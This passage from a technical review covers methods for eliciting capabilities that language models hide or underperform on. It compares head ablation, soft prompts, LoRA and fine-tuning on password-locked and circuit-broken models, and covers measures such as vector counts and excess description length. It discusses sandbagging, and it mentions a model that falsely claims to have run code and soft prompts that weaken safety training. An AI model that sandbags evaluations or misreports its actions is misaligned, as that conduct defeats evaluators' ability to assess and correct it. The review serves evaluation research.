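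In November, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) looked at attention heads instead, in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. They measured how strongly the outputs of each pair of heads varied together across questions, and grouped the heads that tended to vary together. When a model underperformed, heads became less connected to the rest of their group. Niyigaba and colleagues switched off the heads that lost the most connections, or trained a small adjustment to each one.

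Switching heads off worked well on models that had simply been told to underperform. Mistral-24B went from 24% to 53% on MMLU, while switching off the same number of random heads left it at 22%. Training adjustments to the heads on four correct answers raised the score to 71%, compared with 68% for full fine-tuning on the same four. The adjustments also gave steadier results across five runs on Qwen3-32B, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points compared with 19.3 for full fine-tuning. With 16 demonstrations, full fine-tuning was slightly ahead on that model.

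Niyigaba and colleagues also tested the locked models from *The Elicitation Game*. They did not use the password. For honest behavior they substituted a prefill, in which the evaluator writes the opening words of the model's answer and commits it to answering correctly. The table gives accuracy, not the share of the gap recovered:

| Method | Locked base model | Locked instruct model | Circuit-broken base model | Circuit-broken instruct model |
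|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Prefill | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| LoRA | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Trained adjustments to heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

On the password-locked models, five worked examples in plain text beat every method that involved training, apart from a near tie on the instruct model. Fine-tuning had succeeded in earlier work, but Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred examples for multiple-choice questions. Four or so examples can be enough for a prompt but are too few for fine-tuning.

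The results for circuit-broken models need more caution, because a model that picks the right answer letter may still be unable to explain how to do anything. Le and colleagues applied grafting to one of Hofstätter and colleagues' circuit-broken models, and it seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they scored only the answer letter. But the model's text was often incoherent, and the figure fell to 35% when they counted only coherent answers.

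### The missing soft-prompt test

Neither Greenblatt and colleagues nor Niyigaba and colleagues trained soft prompts on their locked models. *The Elicitation Game* compared worded prompts, steering and fine-tuning. Le and colleagues trained one kind of soft prompt, a single prompt for all questions, but only on their circuit-broken model, where it recovered at most 2% of the gap. They don't give its length or training settings. Since fine-tuning also failed on this model, the result is little evidence of which method is better. None of these studies tested a soft prompt on a model that was only password-locked.

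Le and colleagues suggest that circuit-breaking disrupts the model's activity again on every run, so any fixed change near the input gets undone. This can't be the whole explanation, because the password is a fixed change to the input and it restored nearly all of the model's ability. A soft prompt made of the password's own embeddings would do the same if it were long enough and in the same place. Gradient descent apparently didn't find that prompt or an equivalent one. Le and colleagues add that other researchers have defeated circuit breakers by perturbing the embeddings for each input separately, and that related tests can show whether knowledge removed from a model is really gone.

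Nordby has proposed a contest that would fill the gap. One side fine-tunes a model so that some behavior appears only in a certain part of the input space, and the other side tries to elicit that behavior with soft prompts. If the first side can create behavior that no soft prompt elicits, that would seriously weaken the case for using soft prompts in dangerous-capability evaluations. If large soft prompts always elicit the behavior, perhaps after the second side trains several and adjusts the settings, evaluators could trust them more.

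Password-locked models suit this contest. A short password guarantees that a successful soft prompt exists, so a failure would have to come from the search. The fine-tuning side could then lengthen the password, up to a whole document, until a short soft prompt might no longer replace it. For a fair comparison, the searchers should also run LoRA on the same examples and give both methods the same number of attempts to find good settings.

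The comparison would need little data or hardware. Le and colleagues password-locked their multiple-choice models with 160 to 240 training questions, and ran most of their experiments on two consumer graphics cards with 24 GB each. Even if soft prompts did better, some doubt would remain, because a password is an artificial switch. A model that hides an ability without having been deliberately trained to may not have any short input that turns the hiding off.

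### Choosing a method

With only a few demonstrations, the best method depends on the kind of answer. If each demonstration is a long program or proof, fine-tuning has the best record. If the answers are single letters, putting the demonstrations in a text prompt is a better starting point and needs no training. With hundreds of demonstrations or more, soft prompts become a serious option, especially on large models. An evaluator who can score answers but can't write good ones can train the weights with reinforcement learning, which has worked on locked models.

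Soft prompts save some computation compared with full fine-tuning, but little or none compared with LoRA, which also leaves the original weights frozen. Soft prompts may take more computation overall if the evaluator has to repeat the training to find a good learning rate. They have a practical advantage when one model has to do many tasks, since a single batch can contain examples with different soft prompts.

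An evaluator's access sometimes determines which method they can use, as when a developer offers outsiders only a fine-tuning service. An evaluator who has the weights can use any of these methods, and the results of *The Elicitation Game* are a reason to try more than one.

The choice between soft prompts and fine-tuning depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Before a developer publishes a model's weights, the main concern is what people could do with them. Those people can fine-tune the model, so an evaluation that leaves out fine-tuning would understate the risk. It doesn't matter much whether the ability was already in the model or came from the training, as long as the training is cheap enough for others to repeat.

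A soft prompt is more suitable than fine-tuning when the model will stay behind an interface that accepts only text. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt, one that doesn't effectively supply the ability itself, brings it out. They point out that this definition covers abilities that users of such an interface could exploit, but not those that only fine-tuning would reveal. A soft prompt is closer to this standard than fine-tuning because it leaves the weights unchanged, although users can't type it.

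The hardest result to interpret is a high score after LoRA but a low score with a soft prompt. Fine-tuning may have taught the model something new, as it did with the two-coin mixture that no soft prompt could reproduce, or the soft-prompt search may have missed an ability the model already had. An evaluator can check the second possibility by hiding a similar, known ability in a copy of the same model and running the same search on that copy. If the search fails to find the hidden ability, the low score on the original model is poor evidence that the original ability is missing.

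## Separating knowledge from answer format in benchmark scores

A model can also get a low score because it gives the right answer in the wrong form. Benchmarks often use a program that checks for an exact string. If a question asks for the capital of Germany and the program checks for "#### Berlin", a model that replies "It is Berlin" gets no credit. Base models lose the most marks this way because models usually learn to follow format instructions after pretraining.

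In *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026) propose a very short run of prompt tuning before the test. They claim this teaches a model the answer format without adding to its knowledge.

### The seashell question

In a blog post about the paper, Erkan gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Mimi picks up two dozen seashells, Kyle finds twice as many, and Leigh takes a third of Kyle's. How many does Leigh have? The expected answer is "#### 16".

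The base model calculates that Mimi has 24 shells, Kyle has 48 and Leigh has 16. It then repeats the question, gives the answer as 8, explains how to get 16, and starts repeating the question once more. The marking program finds no "#### 16" and counts the answer as wrong.

A simple rule that cuts the text at the next "Question:" and takes the last number before it would recover this answer. Erkan accepts that such rules work when the model has to choose from a fixed list, but argues that they fail on open questions, where a response may contain extra reasoning or several different answers. A rule that works on one model's output may also fail on another's. Base models can be sensitive to very small details of the input. In the experiments for *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026), several base models performed poorly when the prompt ended with a space after the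 colon, often ending the text without answering, while instruction-tuned models handled the extra space.

### Ten vectors and 80 steps

Erkan and colleagues use ordinary prompt tuning, with much less training than usual:

1. Freeze the model and put ten trainable vectors in front of the question.
2. Train the vectors on the benchmark's own training examples for about 80 steps. This uses about 640 examples, or eight per step.
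3. Save the ten vectors and run the model with them on the benchmark's test questions.

Lester and colleagues' training runs went through 1,500 times as many examples as the short version, which takes about a minute and a half for a model with 7 billion weights. Erkan and colleagues tested seven models on seven datasets, and training a separate soft prompt for each of the 49 combinations would take a little over an hour at that speed, though larger models need longer. Erkan compares this with full post-training, which can occupy a computing cluster for weeks.

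With a soft prompt, the seashell answer becomes three short lines of arithmetic followed by "#### 16". It includes the notes in double angle brackets that GSM8K's solutions contain. So the soft prompt makes the model imitate the format of the dataset's worked solutions as well as their last line.

### Knowledge accuracy and format-following accuracy

Erkan and colleagues split the benchmark score into two measures to find out what the training changes. Knowledge accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly, in any format. Format-following accuracy is the share it answers in the required format, correctly or not.

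| Measure | Closed questions, with listed options | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge accuracy | The correct option is the one the model finds most probable | A judge model finds the correct answer anywhere in the response |
| Format-following accuracy | The response exactly matches one of the options | The judge model finds that the response has the expected format |

The judge is Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, and Erkan and colleagues designed its instructions using examples that people had checked.

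On closed questions, the knowledge measure compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer options, so the model doesn't need to write anything. Suppose it gives the correct answer, "A. Berlin", a probability of 0.02 and "B. Munich" a probability of 0.005. The model would probably write something else, but the answer counts as known because Berlin ranks higher. Ranking options is not equivalent to asking the model for an answer, and the title *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* indicates that scores from the two methods change differently as models scale.

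Knowledge accuracy (K) and format-following accuracy (F) limit the ordinary score, which requires an answer to be both correct and in the right form. The score lies between K + F − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of K and F. A model with K = 60% and F = 10% can score at most 10%. If training raises F to 95% without changing K, the score must be between 55% and 60%. These limits are exact only if all three are measured on the same response, which isn't the case for closed questions.

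### Results

Format-following accuracy rose to 90–100% during training, while knowledge accuracy stayed flat. Closed questions took about 40 steps to reach that range, because the model only has to copy one of the options with its letter. Open questions took about 80 because their formats, which include short phrases and mathematical notation, are harder to follow.

Erkan and colleagues compared the soft prompts with two kinds of text prompt. The zero-shot version gave the model a basic prompt and the question, and the three-shot version added three questions with answers from the training data. Base models scored close to zero on most of the benchmarks with either text prompt, and significantly better with the soft prompts. Soft prompts also helped some post-trained models, which can fall into loops too.

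The comparison gave the soft prompts about 640 examples and the text prompts at most three. It also used strict marking, which makes text prompts look worse than necessary. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), Qwen3-14B-Base scored 52.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with a text prompt and no training. The near-zero scores show that base models rarely match an exact format, but a more forgiving marking program might produce useful scores with text prompts alone.

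The soft prompts also left the smallest gap between base models and their post-trained versions. This is encouraging, but a base model can know more than its post-trained version's score shows. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) compares a base model, which completes text, with its instruction-tuned version, which answers through a chat interface. On questions such as which countries border a given country, the base model scored higher for every kind of fact and 0.116 higher overall. A soft-prompted base model that only matches its post-trained version may still have knowledge that neither score captures.

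### Predicting which model will be best

A developer may train several base models, each on a different mixture of data, and want to know which will be best after post-training. Post-training every model is expensive, so Erkan and colleagues suggest ranking the base models with soft prompts instead. They test this by comparing the ranking with that of the post-trained models.

They measure agreement by swap distance, the smallest number of swaps between neighbors that turns one ranking into the other. If the finished models rank A, B, C, D and the base models rank B, A, D, C, the distance is two. It always equals the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders. With n models there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and a random ranking gets half of them wrong on average, so its expected distance is:

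n(n − 1)/4

A random ranking of seven models would average 10.5 swaps, out of a maximum of 21. Erkan describes one ranking of base models without soft prompts as badly scrambled, at about 11 swaps. If all seven models were in that ranking, it was no better than chance. If only six were, chance would give 7.5 swaps, and 11 would be worse than random. Many of the scores were so close to zero that the models effectively tied, and the sorting program then put them in alphabetical order, so any agreement between such a ranking and that of the finished models is mostly luck.

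The soft-prompt rankings matched the rankings of the finished models more reliably than the zero-shot and three-shot rankings did. With only seven models, a random order would come within four swaps about 3.5% of the time, so close agreement is unlikely to be chance. The differences in model size are a bigger problem, because larger models tend to rank higher both before and after post-training. A developer choosing between data mixtures has to rank models of the same size whose scores may differ by only a point or two.

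*Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* supports the general idea with a larger comparison of 61 models on 24 benchmarks. It fine-tunes every model on a benchmark's training data before testing it on that benchmark. Model rankings from different benchmarks agreed with each other far more after fine-tuning than before. These results don't show that training ten input vectors would have the same effect as fine-tuning.

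### Whether knowledge really stays the same

Erkan and colleagues chose step 80 because format-following had levelled off by then and knowledge accuracy had not risen. Their finding that knowledge accuracy stayed flat is therefore partly a result of where they stopped. If it had begun to rise at step 60, they could have stopped there and still reported no gain. Their best evidence against this worry comes from the closed questions, where format-following was complete by step 40 and knowledge accuracy did not rise over the next 40 steps. An evaluator could run a cleaner test by choosing the stopping point on some benchmarks and reporting both measures on others.

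Erkan also argues that ten vectors and 80 steps provide just enough capacity to learn a format. The number of steps is probably the more important limit, because ten vectors can easily store the answers to 640 four-option questions, which contain only 1,280 bits. Memorized answers wouldn't help on separate test questions, but a soft prompt could still learn more general lessons from the training set, and other controls are needed to rule that out.

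A few dozen vectors can change how well a model reasons. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the frozen model scored 76.5% on a set of mathematics tests and its teacher scored 90.2%. A soft prompt of 32 vectors was enough to recover 90% of the teacher's gain. They also gave another model four soft prompts at once, each trained on a different subject. Removing the mathematics prompt lowered the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, by 6.5 points, so the prompt must have carried more than the format of mathematics answers. These soft prompts were longer than Erkan and colleagues', imitated stronger models and had more training, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. But Zhang and colleagues' results show that a soft prompt with few vectors can change more than the answer format.

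The answer format can also affect reasoning. GSM8K's solutions include written working, and a model that works through a problem in steps often does better than one that answers at once. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* reports that, without any training, making Qwen3-14B-Base start its answer with "Alright," raised its MATH-500 score from 52.3% to 83.0%. Similar short opening cues added 16 to 43 percentage points across four base models when the prompt included worked examples. Another base model, SmolLM3-3B, gained only 0.2 points from its cue.

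A learned style can also lower accuracy. When two post-trained Qwen3 models were in thinking mode, where they reason at length before answering, the cues shortened their responses to about a third of the original length and lowered accuracy by 10 points for one model and 7 for the other. Training a soft prompt on GSM8K's short solutions could have the same effect on a model that normally reasons for several pages.

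Erkan and colleagues found no rise in knowledge accuracy on GSM8K, which is good evidence that written working did not greatly improve the models' reasoning. In the seashell example, the base model was already writing out the steps. But the GSM8K evidence depends on how the judge scores rambling answers. The judge gives credit if the correct answer appears anywhere, so a model that answers the seashell question with both 16 and 8 gets full marks for knowledge.

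Suppose a base model gives two different answers to each question, and each has an independent 40% chance of being right. At least one will be right 64% of the time. After training, the model gives one answer and stops. If its reasoning is unchanged, knowledge accuracy should fall to 40%. If knowledge accuracy stays at 64%, the model has become much better at the problems. An unchanged score on open questions could therefore hide a real improvement. Counting only the first complete answer, before and after training, would avoid this problem. Closed questions don't have this problem because the model's ranking of the options always produces exactly one answer.

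The judge may also make ordinary mistakes. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges' ratings of a shopping chatbot's replies with human ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance, and negative for systematic disagreement. On toxicity, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.54 with short instructions, partly because it applied the scale in reverse, and 0.64 with the guidelines written for the human raters.

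Qwen3-32B probably agrees with people far better, because it is a larger model and deciding whether "16" appears in a response is much easier than rating a chatbot's manners. The result still shows why it matters that Erkan and colleagues checked the judge's instructions against human-validated examples. Steady errors would shift the whole line without changing its shape. The more serious risk is a judge that is stricter or more lenient with tidy answers than with messy ones, because training changes how tidy the answers are.

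Janusko and colleagues also trained soft prompts for their judges, which improved agreement in all 12 combinations of model and rating. They concluded that they couldn't tell from their results whether the soft prompts added information about the task or reorganized what the model already had. Erkan and colleagues' separate measures come closer to answering this question, most convincingly for closed questions.

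### An earlier use: measuring social bias

An earlier paper, *Using Soft-Prompt Tuning to Evaluate Bias in Large Language Models* (Tian, Emerson and colleagues, 2023), used soft prompts to test whether models treat social groups differently. The researchers trained eight vectors to make a model label a sentence as positive, neutral or negative, then tested it on simple sentences such as "I identify as ___", filling the blank with words for different groups.

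For each group they calculated a false-positive rate, such as the share of positive and neutral sentences that the model wrongly called negative. They then subtracted the average rate across the groups:

gap(X) = FPR(X) − average FPR

A positive gap for wrongly negative labels means that the model more often mislabels sentences about that group as negative. Tian and colleagues tested six sizes of OPT and two of LLaMA, both open model families from Meta. With soft prompts trained on tweets, seven of the eight models had a significant positive gap for sentences about homosexual people.

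Tian and colleagues preferred trained prompts to handwritten ones because a handwritten prompt can introduce its author's biases and takes a lot of trial and error to word well. They also expected a frozen model to reveal its biases more accurately than a fine-tuned one. But they didn't test handwritten prompts for comparison, and training data can introduce biases too. A net six of the eight models wrongly labeled sentences about adults as negative significantly less often than average after training on tweets, compared with a net two after training on movie reviews.

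## Measuring how much input an ability needs

Nordby's *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, first posted in 2024, proposes measuring how accessible a behavior is to a model by how many trained vectors it takes to produce it. A behavior that needs one vector is easily accessible, while one that needs hundreds is distant. If no number of vectors is enough, the model may be unable to produce the behavior from input alone. Erkan and colleagues needed only ten vectors to get a model to follow an answer format, while performance on a chess task in Nordby's experiments was still improving with hundreds.

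Lester and colleagues had already found that larger models tend to need shorter soft prompts. Nordby reasons that training packs as much useful information as possible into each vector, so the number of vectors reflects how much information the model needs. An evaluator could use this number to check whether a dangerous behavior is becoming easier to elicit from one model to the next.

### Conditional distance and saturation

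Conditional distance is the smallest number of vectors with which a model reaches a chosen level of performance:

C(M, D, T) = min { n : L(M, D, n) ≤ T }

M is the model, D is the data for the task, L(M, D, n) is the loss after training n vectors, and T is the highest acceptable loss. Suppose the loss is 2.1 with one vector, 0.9 with two and 0.4 with three. If T is 0.5, the conditional distance is three.

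Many tasks have no obvious pass mark, so Nordby mostly uses conditional saturation, the point at which another vector no longer helps much:

S(M, D) = min { n : L(M, D, n) − L(M, D, n+1) ≤ ε }

Here ε is the largest improvement that is too small to matter. If a fourth vector lowers the loss from 0.4 to 0.39 and ε is 0.05, the task saturates at three vectors.

Nordby's paper gives the difference as L(M, D, n+1) − L(M, D, n). Extra vectors normally lower the loss, so this difference is negative and meets the condition immediately, whatever the value of ε. The formula above reverses the order so that it measures the improvement.

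An evaluator has to report the loss along with the number of vectors at which a task saturates, because saturation alone doesn't show that a model can do the task. A task saturates at zero vectors both when the model already does it perfectly and when no soft prompt helps at all.

### Tests on small models

Nordby tested three Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million weights, using prompts of 1, 4, 16 and 64 vectors. For chess the prompts went up to 1,024 vectors, and Nordby left out the largest model. The table shows the loss per token on held-out data for the largest model tested on each task:

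| Vectors | Repeat one token (410M) | Repeat nine tokens (410M) | Skip ahead eight tokens (410M) | Pathfinding (410M) | Chess (160M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8 | 15.46 | 12.3 | 3.69 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.158 | 2.82 | 7.48 | 1.08 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 1.82 | 7.26 | 0.635 | 1.41 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.557 | 7.16 | 0.544 | 1.20 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.0023 | 7.10 | 0.588 | 1.01 |
| 256 | | | | | 0.944 |
| 512 | | | | | 0.922 |
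| 1,024 | | | | | 0.910 |

For comparison, a model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8.

In the repetition task, the model has to interrupt a text and repeat a fixed phrase indefinitely. For a one-token phrase, a single vector was almost enough in the 410-million-parameter model, but the smallest model still had a loss of 1.81. For a nine-token phrase about someone called "meowster jones", one vector made the largest model produce mostly the right words in a jumbled order. With 64 vectors, it repeated the phrase correctly.

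The phrase does not appear in the input text, so the soft prompt has to supply it. Because nine tokens contain more information than one, the greater distance partly reflects the length of the phrase rather than the difficulty of repeating things.

The threshold also affects how the models compare. With T = 3, the largest model needs one vector for the nine-token phrase, and the others need between two and four. With T = 0.5, the 160-million-parameter model looks closest because it reaches 0.370 with 16 vectors, while the largest model needs more than 16. With T = 0.01, all three need between 17 and 64 vectors, so their order is unknown.

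In the skipping task, the model has to predict the token eight places ahead instead of the next one. The largest model improved a lot with one vector and very little with more. Nordby takes this as a sign that the larger model needs fewer vectors to specify the ability. But a loss of 7.1 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of only 0.08%, and Nordby found no obvious pattern in the outputs. The soft prompts may simply have made common tokens more likely. Even a perfect predictor would often be wrong eight tokens ahead, so we can't tell from the loss how much ability remained to be found.

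In the pathfinding task, the model is given an eight-by-eight grid and outputs the moves from one point to another. In both larger models, 16 vectors did better than 64. Nordby thinks overfitting is unlikely and suspects that training stopped too early, since most of the larger models' loss curves were still falling. The lowest achievable loss is also unclear, because the example routes contain wasted moves that nobody could predict exactly.

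Chess needed by far the most vectors. The 70-million-parameter model leveled off at about 512, with a loss of 0.994, and the 160-million-parameter model was still improving slightly at 1,024. Even the best-scoring model struggled to produce valid moves. Nordby suggests that the models had little latent chess ability, and that the soft prompts instead combined parts of unrelated mechanisms to improve surface features such as the format of a move. Alternatively, the models might know chess in a different notation that the prompts could not connect to this one. Counting how many of the models' moves were legal would have tested chess ability more directly than the loss did.

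As a control, Nordby tested whether soft prompts could improve ordinary next-token prediction on the text that the Pythia models were trained on. The prompts didn't improve it. The smallest model's loss was 3.41 both without a prompt and with 64 vectors. A large improvement could have meant that the model had been predicting less well than it could.

### Undoing chat training in TinyLlama

Nordby used the same idea to measure how easily input alone can undo fine-tuning. Nordby trained soft prompts for two versions of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, to help them predict ordinary web text from the RedPajama v2 dataset. One version was only pretrained, and the other was also fine-tuned for chat. If chat training had made the model worse at this task, a soft prompt might restore the original performance.

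| Vectors | Loss, pretrained model | Loss, chat model | Gap | Share of original gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3097 | 2.3342 | 0.0245 | 0% |
| 1 | 2.3423 | 2.3535 | 0.0112 | 54% |
| 4 | 2.2916 | 2.3071 | 0.0155 | 37% |
| 16 | 2.2863 | 2.2958 | 0.0095 | 61% |
| 64 | 2.2848 | 2.2935 | 0.0087 | 64% |

With 64 vectors, the chat model's loss falls by 0.0407, which is 166% of the original gap. This makes it look as if the soft prompt has undone the chat training completely and then improved the model further.

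However, the pretrained model also improves, by 0.0249, although it has no chat training to undo. RedPajama differs from TinyLlama's original training text, and a soft prompt can help either model adapt to the difference. If adapting improves both models by 0.0249, only 0.0158 of the chat model's improvement comes from undoing its chat training, which is 64% of the original gap. This figure is uncertain because the two models may not benefit equally from adapting. Using TinyLlama's original training text would remove most of the problem.

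The result for one vector should also be read with caution. Both models get worse, and the gap shrinks by 54% only because the pretrained model gets worse by more. All these gaps are so small that a slightly unlucky training run could change the percentages considerably.

The saturation rule also fails for the chat model, because adding one vector raises L from 2.3342 to 2.3535. L(0) − L(1) is then −0.0193, which is below any positive ε, so the rule stops at zero vectors even though four and 16 vectors give improvements.

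An evaluator could avoid this by choosing the shortest prompt that none of the longer prompts beats by more than ε. With ε = 0.005, both models saturate at 16 vectors. With ε = 0.01, the chat model still saturates at 16, but the pretrained model saturates at four.

Loss on web text is weak evidence of how the chat model behaves as an assistant. The training text contained few formatted dialogues, and the soft-prompted chat model remained far more likely than the pretrained model to write them. But Nordby found that the soft-prompted model was much more willing than the original chat model to behave questionably as an assistant. An evaluator who wants to know how easily users could bypass safety training should measure the model's behavior as an assistant directly.

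### Problems with counting vectors

Each vector has 512 numbers in the smallest Pythia model and 1,024 in the 410-million-parameter model, so a larger model can need fewer vectors partly because each one is larger. Vector size does not explain all of the differences, however. In the skipping task, the largest model reached a loss of 7.48 with one vector, while the smallest only reached 9.75 with 64 vectors, which together have 32 times as many numbers.

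The pathfinding and chess tasks used conditional soft prompts, which are generated by trained networks. To produce 1,024 vectors for the 70-million-parameter model, these networks use about 68 million trained parameters, almost as many as the model itself has. Many of those parameters are probably redundant, but the vector count doesn't show how much training went into the prompt.

Nordby's experiments also roughly quadrupled the number of vectors each time, whereas the saturation formula compares n vectors with n + 1. A small average gain per vector can add up to a worthwhile improvement over many vectors. For chess in the smallest model, going from 64 to 256 vectors lowered the loss by 0.10, or about 0.0005 per vector. An evaluator who set ε at 0.001 per vector might stop soon after 64 and miss most of that improvement.

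Inadequate training is probably the most serious problem. Nordby could not train most tasks to convergence, used the same learning rate throughout, and notes that longer prompts may need more training. If a soft prompt of 16 vectors works and one of four fails, then 16 are enough, but four might also have worked with better training. The measured distance is therefore an upper bound. This is a problem for a safety measure because poor training makes a dangerous ability look less accessible than it is.

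Longer prompts can also fail because the model has to attend accurately to all the vectors. Nordby points out that this may limit tasks that need very large prompts. When the loss stops falling as the prompt gets longer, the model may have run out of latent ability, or it may be unable to use more vectors.

These problems matter less if an evaluator compares models of the same width, trains several prompts at each length, and reports the whole curve of loss against length. Nordby also argues that a model trained by gradient descent can't hide an ability from soft prompts trained the same way, but that claim depends on a much better search than was possible in these experiments.

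### Counting trained weights

Another approach is to count how many of the model's own parameters need to change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) compares training a small random selection of parameters with full fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

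A hundred numbers is very few. A single soft-prompt vector has about five times as many, even in the smallest Pythia model.

Recovery followed an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grew. This held across tasks, model families and sizes, and for reasoning models too. One possible explanation is that each trained parameter helps point the model towards knowledge it already has. The parameter counts are upper bounds, like Nordby's distances, because fewer parameters might be enough if they were chosen better.

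Counting parameters allows much finer steps than counting vectors and requires no adjustment for the model's width. But weight tuning can change the rules by which a model matches one token with another, which no input can do, so a low parameter count does not guarantee that a short soft prompt would work. The measure also depends on how well full fine-tuning works. If fine-tuning does not improve the model, there is no performance gap to recover.

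The amount of training needed also depends on model size. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 were enough to bring out substantial reasoning ability in a 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5. A rank-1 LoRA also worked well at this size. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights gained little from the worked solutions or got worse. The number of examples a small model needs may therefore be a poor guide to how many a large model needs.

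In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) test for hidden tendencies by limiting how many parameters they train. They train a random fraction of a LoRA's parameters on examples of a behavior, then divide the resulting behavior score by the score after training all of them. A model that already shows the behavior in some rare situation should need a smaller fraction to learn to show it everywhere.

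One test case was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the LoRA parameters, the ratio was 0.64 for this behavior. It was 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that a large search over prompts had failed to find in the model.

The method usually works only with 3% to 25% of the parameters. With fewer, the models learn nothing, and with all of them, any model can learn the behavior. The best fraction also varies. For expressions of distress in Google's Gemma 3, Kane and colleagues report that 5% was enough in one comparison but 15% to 25% was needed in another. They have not established how often the test gives false alarms or misses a behavior, so an evaluator would need to try several fractions and run controls each time.

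### Counting bits

Counts of vectors or weights measure the size of the container that training fills, but a task might use only a small part of it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, instead estimate how much useful information a model takes from its training examples. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), takes four steps to calculate:

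1. Before training on an example, record the probability p that the model gives to the correct answer. The cost of the answer is −log₂ p bits, so an answer with a probability of 1/8 costs three bits.
2. Train on the example, then do the same with the next one. Add up the costs from the first pass through all n examples.
3. Finish training, including any further passes, and measure the average cost of an answer on held-out examples.
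4. Multiply this average by n and subtract it from the total in step 2.

As a formula, with θᵢ₋₁ for the trained parameters just before example i and θ* for the final ones:

EDL = Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁) − n × L_test(θ*)

Donoway and colleagues explain this with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends the answers one at a time, in a code based on the model's current predictions, so an answer takes less code the more likely the model rates it. After each answer, both train their copies on it. Bob ends up with the same trained model as Alice, though she never sent him any weights. The first term of the formula is the length of her whole message. The second is the length of a message that encodes the same number of new answers with the final model, so the difference is the part of her message that improved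 the model's predictions.

Suppose two models both start at three bits per answer and end at half a bit, after training on the same four examples:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of answer 1 | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Cost of answer 2 | 0.5 bits | 2.5 bits |
| Cost of answer 3 | 0.5 bits | 2 bits |
| Cost of answer 4 | 0.5 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Total | 4.5 bits | 9 bits |
| Four new answers with the final model | 2 bits | 2 bits |
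| EDL | 2.5 bits | 7 bits |

Models A and B perform equally well before training and equally well after it, but model A needed only one example to identify the task. It probably had the ability already, whereas model B had to learn more from the data.

Memorization does not count towards EDL. If the answers are random coin flips, each takes one bit to encode, both in training and on new examples, so the EDL is about zero however thoroughly the model memorizes the training set. By contrast, a soft prompt's length is the same whether it encodes a rule or a list of answers.

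A single yes-or-no answer can sometimes carry many bits, though the average can't exceed one bit if the model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to 1,024 rules, and only one of them gives "yes" to a certain question. A "yes" then has a probability of 1/1,024, so it carries ten bits and rules out all the other rules. This may be how one example can bring out a latent ability: the model can already do several tasks, and the example shows which one to do.

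Donoway and colleagues expect the EDL per example to fall steadily as a dataset grows if the model already has the ability. If the model has to learn something new, the EDL per example may rise first. Their simplified explanation is that some tasks require several separate pieces of knowledge, and later examples become useful in combination with earlier ones. If there are ten pieces and each example contains one at random, seeing them all takes about 29 examples on average. Learning an answer format can disturb this pattern because the model picks up the format quickly, before it makes progress on the task, so they recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer.

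Experimental results so far support the idea. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that a few bits from one example can elicit a large part of a model's best performance, and that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. The experiments covered arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

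Donoway and colleagues also preview results from a companion paper that used Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models with 1 to 14 billion weights. In one experiment, teaching a model multiplication beforehand reduced the information it needed for a related task by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between unrelated tasks, because the researchers controlled whether the model had the relevant skill.

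In the companion results, methods such as LoRA began to do worse than full fine-tuning once the EDL exceeded a threshold, which was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for existing abilities and more than 1 bit for new ones. Existing abilities therefore need more parameters per bit, but far fewer bits. For example, an existing ability that takes 100 bits would need at least 1,000 to 10,000 parameters, while a new one that takes 100,000 bits might need up to 100,000. Donoway and colleagues don't have a theory that predicts these thresholds, which may differ for soft prompts.

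EDL is an imperfect unit because it depends on the training method. A low learning rate can raise it by making the model improve more slowly. Larger batches can raise it too, because every example in a batch is scored before the model learns from any of them. If model A trained on batches of 32, its first batch would contribute 32 × 2.5 = 80 bits instead of 2.5. Evaluators can compare EDL values fairly only if they use the same training procedure for each, and even then a single run gives only an estimate.

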